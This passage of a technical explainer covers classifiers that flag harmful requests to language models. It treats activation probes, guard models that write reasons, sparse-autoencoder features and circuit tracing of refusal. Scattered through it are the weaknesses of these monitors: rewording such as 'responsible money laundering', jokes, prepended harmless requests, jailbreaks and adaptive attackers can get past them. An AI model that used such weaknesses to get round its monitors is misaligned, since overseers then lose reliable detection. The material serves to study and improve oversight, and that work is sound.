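score = Σₖ maxⱼ (*v*ₖ·*y*ⱼ)

where *v*ₖ holds the learned weights of head *k*. Adding ordinary tokens can't lower this score, so the probes trained this way missed almost no malicious long inputs. However, they also flagged between 7.76% and 82.14% of the harmless ones, as one would expect if a million tokens offer a million chances of a high score.

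For further tests, the team selected a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Trained without any long texts, it missed 3.03% of the long malicious inputs and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless ones. An ordinary attention probe did about as well once the researchers trained it on long inputs, but that training took 22 times as much compute.

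The team also built a two-threshold cascade in which the selected probe decides clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper's appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting, and the error bars are wide, so the exact share and the size of the gain are uncertain. The main argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The researchers write that one rolling-window variant outperformed every language model they tried, but in their own results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower overall error.

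"Overall error" here depends on how much each kind of mistake is judged to matter. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false flags on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false flags on harmless security questions. They explain that ordinary requests should almost never be flagged, while an occasional flag on a harmless security question is acceptable. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on the validation data. According to their list of splits, those data contained no harmless security questions, so mistakes on such questions did not affect the threshold.

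With a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5, the same type of probe flagged 2.01% of short harmless security questions, down from 6.71%, but missed 16.71% of short malicious requests, up from 8.58%. The choice of weights might therefore be most of the reason Google's probe flagged a particular question.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the random values, or seed, from which its training starts. The team trained each type of probe with 100 different seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. For one type, the test error was 7.6% for the median seed, 4.5% for the chosen seed and 2.2% for the best seed. In another case, choosing by validation error gave a slightly worse probe than the median. Overall, the type of probe made much more difference than the seed. But two probes with the same design and training data can still disagree about a particular request, so an explanation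 of a flag applies only to the probe that produced it.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test probes that read every layer, as Anthropic's does, or check whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. Their error bars were too large for them to recommend a single best design. They mainly studied one kind of misuse, but also tried their probes on 12 public datasets with an open-weight model. The ordinary attention probe was among the best on those datasets because the training and test texts were alike, although it had missed most of the long malicious inputs in the main study.

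Determined attackers remain a problem for both companies. Anthropic's testers found one serious way around its system in about 198,000 attempts, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### When the wording or the data change

A probe can also misclassify a short, ordinary sentence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. These include medical and financial questions as well as malicious ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples.

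Because the probe might rely on particular words, the researchers removed examples in which words such as "minor" revealed the label. The probe still made such mistakes. Someone who had used the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery asked a question that the probe rated as high-stakes, but the rating changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Ethical wording could have the opposite effect, and prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could make the probe fail. Jokes could also make it fail, as could a harmless request placed before a harmful one.

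These prompts were hand-written to find weaknesses, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The probe did much better than a classifier based on word counts, so it was using more than vocabulary. On average across six datasets from other sources, it had a 91.6% chance of ranking a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one. But that measure is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. When the researchers allowed only 1% false positives, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. They conclude that such a probe shouldn't make decisions that affect users directly but could choose cases for closer inspection.

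The researchers' own cascade sent the language model the cases whose scores were nearest the median, because they expected the probe to be least certain there. This made sense for their test data, half of which were high-stakes. In live traffic, where almost everything is low-stakes, the median score would belong to an ordinary message, and the researchers advise against using this rule in deployment.

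Other studies find the same sensitivity to distribution shift. Wang and colleagues' probes lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more mixed results from four model families. Probes for harmful requests clearly beat classifiers that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

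The same study found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another. A probe can keep ranking texts in roughly the right order while all its scores shift up or down, so the old threshold flags far too much or too little. The researchers advise anyone who deploys such a probe to recalibrate it and measure false positives on their own data. The same advice applies to probes that detect malicious input to agents. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding only 32 labelled texts from the intended setting.

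It may also be possible to train probes that rely less on incidental features of the training data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted a model to adopt contrasting personas, such as an honest and a deceptive one, and found the main directions in which its activations differed. Probes trained on only those directions generalised better across ten datasets than probes trained on the full activations. However, the study covered deception and flattery by the model, not malicious requests from users.

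### What an auditor can read from a probe

When a linear probe averages its token scores, an auditor can break down the final score exactly, which is rare among explanations of a neural network's output. Each token contributes (*w*·*h*ₜ)/*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, and these contributions plus the constant *b* add up to the final score. If the probe reads several layers, the auditor can also split each token's contribution by layer.

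Other ways of combining scores take a little more work to audit. With a maximum over windows, only the highest-scoring window counts, and the auditor can list the next-highest to see whether the flag would survive without it. With a moving average, a token's influence halves at each later step. An attention probe gives each token a weight and a value, and multiplies them to get the token's contribution. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which "jammer" had a high value but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the prompt low-stakes. With invented numbers, a value of +6 and a weight of 0.05 contribute 0.3, while a value of −1 and a weight of 0.5 contribute −0.5, so an auditor who saw only the values would expect the wrong result.

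In Anthropic's system, an auditor can trace only part of the decision exactly to individual tokens, namely the term equal to 0.55 times the probe's logit. The other term comes from a language model and can't be broken down so simply.

The activations at each token contain information from earlier in the text, so a high-scoring token may not be the word that caused the flag, even where the arithmetic is exact. In "I run this server, so show me how to break into it", the score might peak at "it" because of "break into", or be lower because of "I run this server". To find out which words matter, the auditor has to change words, rerun the model and compare the scores.

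It is harder to determine what the weights *w* represent. Training finds a direction in the activations that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, but several properties may separate them equally well. The direction could correspond to malicious intent, the topic of weapons, a writing style common in synthetic data, or some mixture of these. As with the toy classifier, high accuracy on similar data doesn't establish which, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit even shuffled labels. Anthropic's summary describes the activity its probe reads as something along the lines of "this seems harmful". The published tests show that the probe's scores predict which exchanges are harmful, but they don't show that the direction represents a judgment of harm.

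The ablation described earlier can't show what the direction represents, because deleting the activations' component along *w* makes *w*·*h* zero and gives every token a score of exactly *b*. A useful test has to intervene before the layer that the probe reads. The auditor could run interchange tests at an early layer, using prompts that differ only in who owns the server and prompts that differ only in vocabulary, and see which difference affects the probe's score more.

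The results of such tests may not hold after a model is updated. In the study of four model families, the direction for harmful requests rotated by up to 35 degrees between a base model and the models its developers derived from it. A probe trained on the base model still ranked texts about as well on both of the later models tested. A company could therefore keep a probe through several updates without noticing any loss of accuracy, while the concepts that raise or lower its score gradually changed.

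## Explaining why a moderation model flagged a message

Moderators reviewing a flagged message and users appealing a flag need a reason in words, which a probe's score doesn't provide. Developers have tried having the moderation model write a short justification with its verdict, and listing the sparse autoencoder features that were active while a model processed the message. The justification is easier to read, but the feature list is closer to the model's computation. Either can describe the message accurately without identifying what caused the flag.

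### Reasons written by the moderation model

A guard model is a language model that moderates the inputs and outputs of another model. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that reads a set of written policies together with the message. It writes out its reasoning and labels the message safe or unsafe, with the category of any violation. Because the policies are part of the input, an operator should be able to change them without retraining the guard. The training data covered 167 policies from 19 sets.

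The training had two stages. The researchers first showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct verdict and category for a sample of messages, asked it to explain them, and trained the guard on 1,383 of the resulting explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces several outputs for each message and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward was

*R* = *R*(format) × (*α*₁ *R*(verdict) + *α*₂ *R*(category))

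where *α*₁ and *α*₂ add up to 1. The verdict and category terms are 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The format term checks such things as the order of the parts, repetition and excessive length.

The reward formula does not check whether the reasoning is true. A guard model that flags a bomb threat under the right category "because the message is in English" gets the same reward as one that gives the bomb as its reason. Training could still favour sound reasoning indirectly, but only if sound reasoning leads to more correct verdicts.

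*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation model, OmniGuard, that gives written reasons for its verdicts on images, video and audio as well as text. It is meant to catch harmful combinations of harmless parts, such as the words "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. For each of the more than 210,000 training examples, a larger model received the content, the correct label and any violated categories, and wrote a critique justifying the label. OmniGuard learned to reproduce the label, categories and critique, so its critiques imitate justifications written after the answer was known. The paper lists the verdict first and the critique last. If the model writes them in that order, the critique can't have influenced the verdict, because a language model writes from left to right.

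### A guard that gives no reasons

Researchers can remove the reasoning to test whether it improves the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) used 127,465 training examples that each had a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. Na trained the same base model twice, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to give only the verdict. Na also trained LeanGuard, a small encoder (a network that reads the whole text at once and outputs a label without writing anything).

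The table shows average F1 scores on public benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.

| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

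GuardReasoner, an existing reasoning guard trained on the same examples with an additional stage, scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard matched it with about a hundredth of the computation. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's confidence scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave few intermediate values for setting a threshold.

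The comparison on Llama is the most informative because only the reasoning differs. It suggests that written reasoning isn't needed for accuracy on these benchmarks, at least in small models trained to imitate it. Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help with policies that take several steps to apply. He didn't test larger models that reason at length.

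He also looked for signs that the guard's verdict is set before it writes its reasoning. When he had it write new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. A linear probe trained on the guard's activations at the verdict gave about the same confidence of harm near the start of the reasoning, 0.67, as it did at the verdict. He concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached.

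Even if that is right, a particular rationale may be true. A guard could flag a message because it names a victim and a date, and only afterward write a rationale that correctly gives that reason. Stable verdicts don't show that the rationale is false either, because ten versions of the reasoning might all cite the victim and the date. The accuracy comparison averages over thousands of messages, so a reviewer can't use it to determine why the guard flagged this one.

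A more direct check is to change the details cited in the rationale. Suppose the guard flags "I'll be at your school gate on Friday, and you'll be sorry" and gives the named place and time as its reason. The auditor can remove both and run the guard again. If the flag stays, those details weren't necessary. If it disappears, the auditor should also try deleting other words, since a borderline verdict may flip after almost any edit.

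### What a sparse autoencoder keeps and loses

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor something to examine besides the guard's own account. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For a list of activations *h*, the autoencoder first computes how active each feature *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*h* + *c*ᵢ)

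It then tries to rebuild the activations from the active features:

*ĥ* = *b*₀ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *e*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ and *b*₀ are also learned. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second forces most features to zero by penalising their activity. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

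The second term also removes weak signals, which matters for moderation. In an invented example, an autoencoder has two features whose directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and *λ* is 1. If the activations contain an amount *a* along one direction, the value of *f* that minimises (*a* − *f*)² + *f* is *a* − 0.5 when *a* is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Activations of (3, 0.4) therefore become (2.5, 0). The squared length of the error is less than 5% of that of the original activations, but the reconstruction loses everything along the second direction.

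Now suppose a linear probe with weights *w* = (0, 5) and constant *b* = −1 flags any score above 0. It gives these activations a score of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, a flag. The score splits exactly into parts:

*w*·*h* + *b* = (*w*·*b*₀ + *b*) + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*w*·*d*ᵢ) + *w*·(*h* − *ĥ*)

With *b*₀ at zero, the constant part is −1, the features contribute 0 and the reconstruction error contributes 2. A list of active features would include the first feature, even though it had no effect on the flag. An auditor who explains a probe with an autoencoder should also report the reconstruction error's contribution, since it measures how much of the score the features leave out.

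The loss can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, used fewer than 300 features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may be irrelevant to a given decision, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

### A decision tree over features

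If the classifier receives only the features, none of its score can come from the reconstruction error. The company Variance has applied this idea to violent threats by feeding features into a decision tree and using the path through the tree as the explanation. Variance describes the work as early and not benchmarked, so it is evidence that such a system can be built but doesn't show that it moderates well.

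Variance used a public autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. About 121 of its features are active at a time. Goodfire has deprecated its demo interface and API for the autoencoders, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, but it had also released the autoencoder for download.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. A hypothetical tree for detecting threats might first check whether a feature labelled "intent to injure" is above 0.6, and pass the message if it isn't. If it is, a second test passes the message if a feature labelled "games and sport" is above 0.4 and flags it otherwise.

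| Message | "Intent to injure" | "Games and sport" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be outside your house with a knife" | 0.9 | 0.0 | Flagged, correctly |
| "I'm going to destroy you at chess tonight" | 0.7 | 0.8 | Passed, correctly |
| "I'll snipe you from the tower on the new map" | 0.8 | 0.1 | False positive |

The tree flagged the third message because it followed the path "intent to injure, no game". The path shows the reviewer the mistake, since the message is about a game but the games feature barely responded. A list of the most active features would probably have left out the games feature.

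The path doesn't show why the language model activated "intent to injure", or whether the label is right. It is also useful only if it is short. In an earlier demonstration, Goodfire used three features of a smaller Llama model, including "business expansion", to build a tree that classified the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy. Adding features might make such a tree more accurate, but a reviewer would struggle to follow a path with forty tests.

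### How features get their labels

Autoencoders have too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI introduced the usual method for scoring these labels in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a description of what activates a neuron, a single unit of the network. It then used only that description to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Descriptions of about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

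Templeton and colleagues found that randomly selected features were significantly more interpretable than randomly selected neurons on a similar test. But safety features, which concern rare and sensitive topics, still get mediocre scores.

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) released the largest public set of labelled features for moderation. They labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. To find candidates, they took queries on these topics and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept, changing as little else as possible. A feature qualified if it was active on enough of the originals and on few of the rewrites.

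DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a label for each feature from texts that activated it to different degrees. To score the labels, the researchers split each text into segments and had a model predict from the label which segments would activate the feature. Using eight segments per text took about 55% less computation than scoring individual tokens, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8. The team also had people label activations for 200 features as a check.

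DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged a score of about 0.33, and 80% of them scored above 0.2, the level Weng and colleagues treat as interpretable by humans. A correlation of 0.33 means the label's predictions account for about 11% of the variation in the feature's activity. Such a label may well name the right topic, but it predicts poorly whether the feature will respond to a particular message.

The number of safety features the team found also depends on the autoencoder's settings. At one layer, they found 366 when the autoencoder could use 20 features at a time, 1,160 when it could use 200, and none when it could use 2,000. The model was the same each time, so the database is better understood as one possible breakdown of the model's activations than as an inventory of its concepts.

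Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature, labelled as being about web development instructions, was specific to the programming language Dart. Texts written to match the old labels did not activate either feature. The researchers chose these examples to promote their own labelling method, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

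Vague labels can also mislead moderators. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives two machine-written labels for one feature of GPT-2 Small. The first is "mentions of threats and potential dangers in various contexts", and the second emphasises geopolitical and security threats. A moderator who saw the first label beside a flagged message might suspect a threat against a person, but the second might suggest a discussion of the news.

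### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested classifiers on prompts with harmful intent. They found that a classifier built on a few features relied more on accidents of its training data and coped worse with unfamiliar messages. If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, such a classifier should have done better on both counts.

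They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from a different distribution. The last group came from other datasets and contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) absent from training. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes restricted to a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

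Part of the problem was that the reconstruction lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original *h*, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An autoencoder that seems adequate on familiar data can therefore lose information that a classifier needs on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the features capture accidental patterns just as well as real ones.

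The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read the data, but they cite a parallel study that found such patterns with simpler methods.

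Other results from the period are mixed. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes also beat feature-based ones at detecting deception, and an Anthropic study in which features had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, a 2025 conference paper by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, reports that features outperformed classifiers built on a model's raw activations or on word counts in safety-related tasks, with F1 scores above 0.8 out of 1. This weakens any claim that features are always worse, but it doesn't overturn DeepMind's result, which concerned a particular task and a deliberate change of data.

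A decision tree over features gives a moderation team a readable path to each decision, but it may make more errors on unfamiliar messages. Keeping the linear probe and using features only to explain it avoids the extra errors, but the explanation may not account for all of the probe's score.

### From an active feature to the cause of a flag

Suppose a feature labelled "violent threat" was active on a flagged message. Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that the concept is present whenever the feature is active from the claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They tested the second claim by setting features to artificial values. A label score measures only how well the label describes what activates the feature.

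The texts that most strongly activate a feature may not show how it affects the model's output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a feature in an OpenAI model. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most strongly as political argumentation. When the researchers added the feature to the model's activations, the model wrote inflammatory text, often with violent rhetoric. A moderator who saw "political argument" beside a flag might conclude that the system was censoring politics, when the feature's effect had more to do with aggression.

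Testing every feature by removing it takes too long when there are two million, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate the effect first. Adapted from their setting to a flag, the estimated drop in the score when a feature's direction is reset to its average value is

(*g*·*d*ᵢ) × ((*h* − *h̄*)·*d*ᵢ)

where *g* measures how steeply the score rises with each activation, *h̄* is the average activations and *d*ᵢ has length 1. A feature ranks high only if it is unusually active and the score is sensitive to it. In two case studies of misbehaving models, the top 100 features by this kind of estimate included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation.

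The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which fails for a very confident classifier. At a logit of 7, the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.999 and has a slope of about 0.0009. If a feature contributes 10 to the logit, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the probability by 0.009. Removing it actually lowers the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.05, which would cancel most flags. Using the logit as the score avoids the error caused by the sigmoid. For a decision tree, whose output jumps at each threshold, the auditor has to change the feature's value and run the tree again.

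None of this helps if the relevant feature is missing from the autoencoder. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in an autoencoder with 34 million features. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, so features for new slang and coded threats may be missing too. Weng and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Qwen about 20 pornographic websites. Three features tracked adult content on the other sites but barely activated for OnlyFans, although the model confidently classified it as adult. The model may have used features the team hadn't identified.

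About 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, but *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) finds that some of these still affect whether a model refuses. Weng and colleagues give a possible example in which Qwen refused a request about child trafficking in English but complied in Hindi. The activation of a feature they had labelled as exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 in English to 0 in Hindi. They call such patterns correlational, and they tested only some features for causal effects.

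To find an absence like this, an auditor needs a second message that the system handled differently, such as a translation or close paraphrase. The features that differ between the two messages may explain the decision, and the auditor can use an interchange test to check whether restoring one of them changes it.

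## Tracing how open-weight models get from detecting a topic to refusing

Language models that recognise a politically sensitive topic may refuse to discuss it, repeat state propaganda, answer factually or make up an unrelated story. Frank describes these different responses in the preprint *How Alignment Routes* and tries to find the components that connect recognising a topic to refusing to discuss it.

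A single model's responses can vary almost as much. Frank put 120 political questions in 15 categories to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had three other language models classify the answers. Qwen refused all eight questions about Tiananmen Square, one about the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and nothing else. Half of its answers on Tibet were slanted towards the government, while all eight on Hong Kong were factual. (Human raters who checked a sample of Frank's outputs found that the automated judges undercounted refusals.)

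Frank's companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had already shown that the political signal affects how models answer. Deleting the direction for political sensitivity from the activations of four models led three to answer accurately. The fourth confabulated in 72% of cases, often describing the wrong historical event, and Frank concludes that its factual knowledge overlaps with the deleted direction. To check that the effect was specific, Frank also tried deleting a sentiment direction, a formality direction or a random one. But a direction runs through the whole network, so these results don't identify the components responsible.

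### Perfect probes on shuffled labels

An auditor has to know that the detection result is real before looking for those components. The companion study trained its probes on 48 prompts, 24 sensitive and 24 matched controls. In Qwen3-8B, each prompt has 4,096 activations at a given layer. Finding weights that reproduce every label therefore means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is almost always possible whatever the labels are.

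For example, suppose a probe is trained on two prompts with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), labeled +1 and −1. The weights (−1, 1) reproduce those labels exactly. If someone swaps the labels, the weights (1, −1) fit perfectly too, so the probe has learned only how to tell these two prompts apart.

Frank shuffled the 48 labels 200 times and trained a new probe each time. From layer 3 onward, the probes still matched the shuffled labels on 100% of their training prompts. Probes that separated food from technology also scored 100%, so a perfect score on political prompts was not evidence that the model treated politics specially.

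On prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% accuracy (chance), while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. In a harder test, Frank trained probes on five political topics and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising one topic's vocabulary. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%.

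Those last figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini, but it stayed within six points for the other six models. Some held-out topics also had only two prompts.

Harm probes can also do worse on an unfamiliar category. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 1.00 on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.78 when the researchers entirely held out the hardest category of another test set. An auditor who knows only that a probe has a perfect score should also ask how many prompts its developers trained it on.

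### Three ways to rank 1,152 heads

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 in total.

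Frank searched them using pairs of prompts with the same structure, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" The search had three steps.

In the first step, Frank calculated each head's direct contribution to a refusal. The model chooses its next token by comparing the final total with a list of weights for every possible token. Because the total is a sum, anyone can calculate how much each head adds to the score of any token. If *x* is the head's output after rescaling, its contribution is

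*x*·(*u*(refuse) − *u*(answer))

where *u*(refuse) is the average of the weights for a fixed set of refusal tokens, and *u*(answer) holds the weights for the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the control question. Frank subtracted the contribution on the control prompt from that on the sensitive one. This method is known as direct logit attribution.

Heads in layers 28 to 35 ranked highest. The head Frank eventually singled out, head 17 in layer 17, ranked below 150th. The ranking was also unstable. When Frank resampled the 24 prompt pairs used at this stage, the top-ten lists overlapped by an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

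In the second step, ablation, Frank deleted the political direction from the output of one candidate head at a time and measured how much the signal towards refusal weakened. This time, heads in layers 22 and 23 had the largest effects. Head 7 in layer 22 ranked first, at 8.8%, and the head in layer 17 ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

Ablation shows whether the model uses a head's output, but a head may do the same job on every prompt. The third step, the interchange test, checks whether the head carries information specific to the sensitive prompt. Frank took the model's answer to the control question and measured how unlikely that text was after each prompt. Let *L* be the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher for less likely text. The gap between the prompts is

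*G* = *L*(sensitive) − *L*(control)

Frank copied one head's activation from the other prompt and expressed necessity and sufficiency as shares of this gap:

necessity = [*L*(sensitive) − *L*(sensitive, head from control)] / *G*

sufficiency = [*L*(control, head from sensitive) − *L*(control)] / *G*

Head 17 in layer 17 scored 1.1% for necessity and 0.3% for sufficiency, the best combination among the heads tested. Frank calls this head the gate and the heads in layers 22 and 23 amplifiers. If *G* were 2, for example, a typical token of the control answer would be about 7.4 times less likely after the sensitive prompt. Swapping the gate's activation would make each token about 2% more likely, leaving nearly all of the gap.

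The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects on the 120 prompt pairs 10,000 times, and no tested head matched the gate's combined score in any trial.

However, Frank ran the interchange test on only ten heads chosen in advance. The test needs about four runs of the model for each pair and head, which comes to 4,800 runs for ten heads and more than 550,000 for all 1,152. The gate is therefore the strongest of the ten heads tested, and one of the other 1,142 may be stronger. An earlier version of the preprint also reported that the interchange test's top ten heads stayed the same under resampling, but this was guaranteed because only ten heads were tested.

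Another weakness of the measure is that part of *G* probably reflects the change of subject, since even an uncensored model would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall. A head that carries the subject could therefore score well even if it has nothing to do with policy. The gate could also account for more than 1.1% of the part of the gap that comes from policy. Comparing the sensitive prompt with a differently phrased question that the model answers about the same event would help to separate subject from policy.

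### How a head can matter while contributing under 1%

According to Frank, the gate and amplifier heads directly contribute less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output. Direct attribution counts only what a head itself adds to the final scores, not its influence on later heads.

In an invented example, a gate adds 0.05 to the refusal score. It also writes a 1 into a part of the activations that has no direct effect on the choice of token. Two later heads each multiply that 1 by 3 and add the result to the refusal score, bringing the total to 6.05. The gate directly contributes only 0.8% of that total, but removing it eliminates the whole 6.05 because the later heads then have nothing to multiply.

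Qwen3-8B shows a weaker version of this pattern. When Frank removed the gate, the contributions of five of six later heads fell by between 5% and 26%. The sixth rose by about 10%, and Frank classifies it as a head that works against refusal. Immediately after layer 17, the gate's direct contribution ranked second among all heads. At the model's output, it was no longer in the top 20 because later heads had added much more.

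Removing any head slightly disturbs the heads after it, so Frank also removed ten random heads at similar depths for comparison. On 20 prompt pairs in Qwen3-8B, removing the gate reduced later contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them. An ordinary head would have a larger effect than all ten random heads about one time in eleven, so a larger set of random heads would make the evidence more convincing.

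The same test in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows a minor flaw in the measurement. When Frank removed a gate in layer 13, the measured contribution of a head in layer 12 also fell slightly, even though layer 12 runs before layer 13. This is probably because the calculation rescales every contribution by the size of the final activations, which the removal changes. A very small fall in a later head's contribution therefore doesn't prove that the head depends on the gate.

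In Qwen3-8B, swapping the output of the most important MLP layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate on the same scale. The difference isn't surprising, since the gate is only one of 32 heads in its layer, but an audit confined to attention heads would miss much of the cause. The gate still had an effect on prompts where the MLP layers contributed most.

Direct attribution can miss a whole attention layer as well as a single head. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct attribution assigned attention almost no role. They then accounted for indirect effects by multiplying each component's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. By this estimate, attention in layer 40 opposed refusal about as strongly as the experts in a later layer promoted it.

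Their other model, Sarvam-30B, handles English and major Indian languages. It represented harm in nearly the same way in every language tested, yet refused harmful requests less reliably in the Indian ones. The direction for harm was almost perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal, and this change was largest in the final layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude, as Frank does, that detection and refusal are separate stages. In the Hindi example from Weng and colleagues, however, the feature for the harmful topic was inactive, so uneven refusal may have different causes in different models.

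The two studies differ on when the model settles on a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, each layer's contributions at the end of the prompt almost match those at the first word of the answer, which Frank takes as evidence that the model decides before it answers. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering. Strengthening the harm direction for a single step did not make refusal words more likely at the output, but strengthening it at every step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. An auditor who examined only the prompt could miss a cause that takes effect while a model like Sarvam-30B is reasoning.

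### Removing the gate barely changes refusals

Frank's measurements described so far concern internal scores or the probability of a given text. To see whether the heads control actual refusals, Frank altered groups of heads in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and had two people rate the model's answers to harmful requests. The raters, who didn't know which heads Frank had altered, agreed on 194 of 198 answers, and a third rater settled the other four.

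| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in the main amplifier's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

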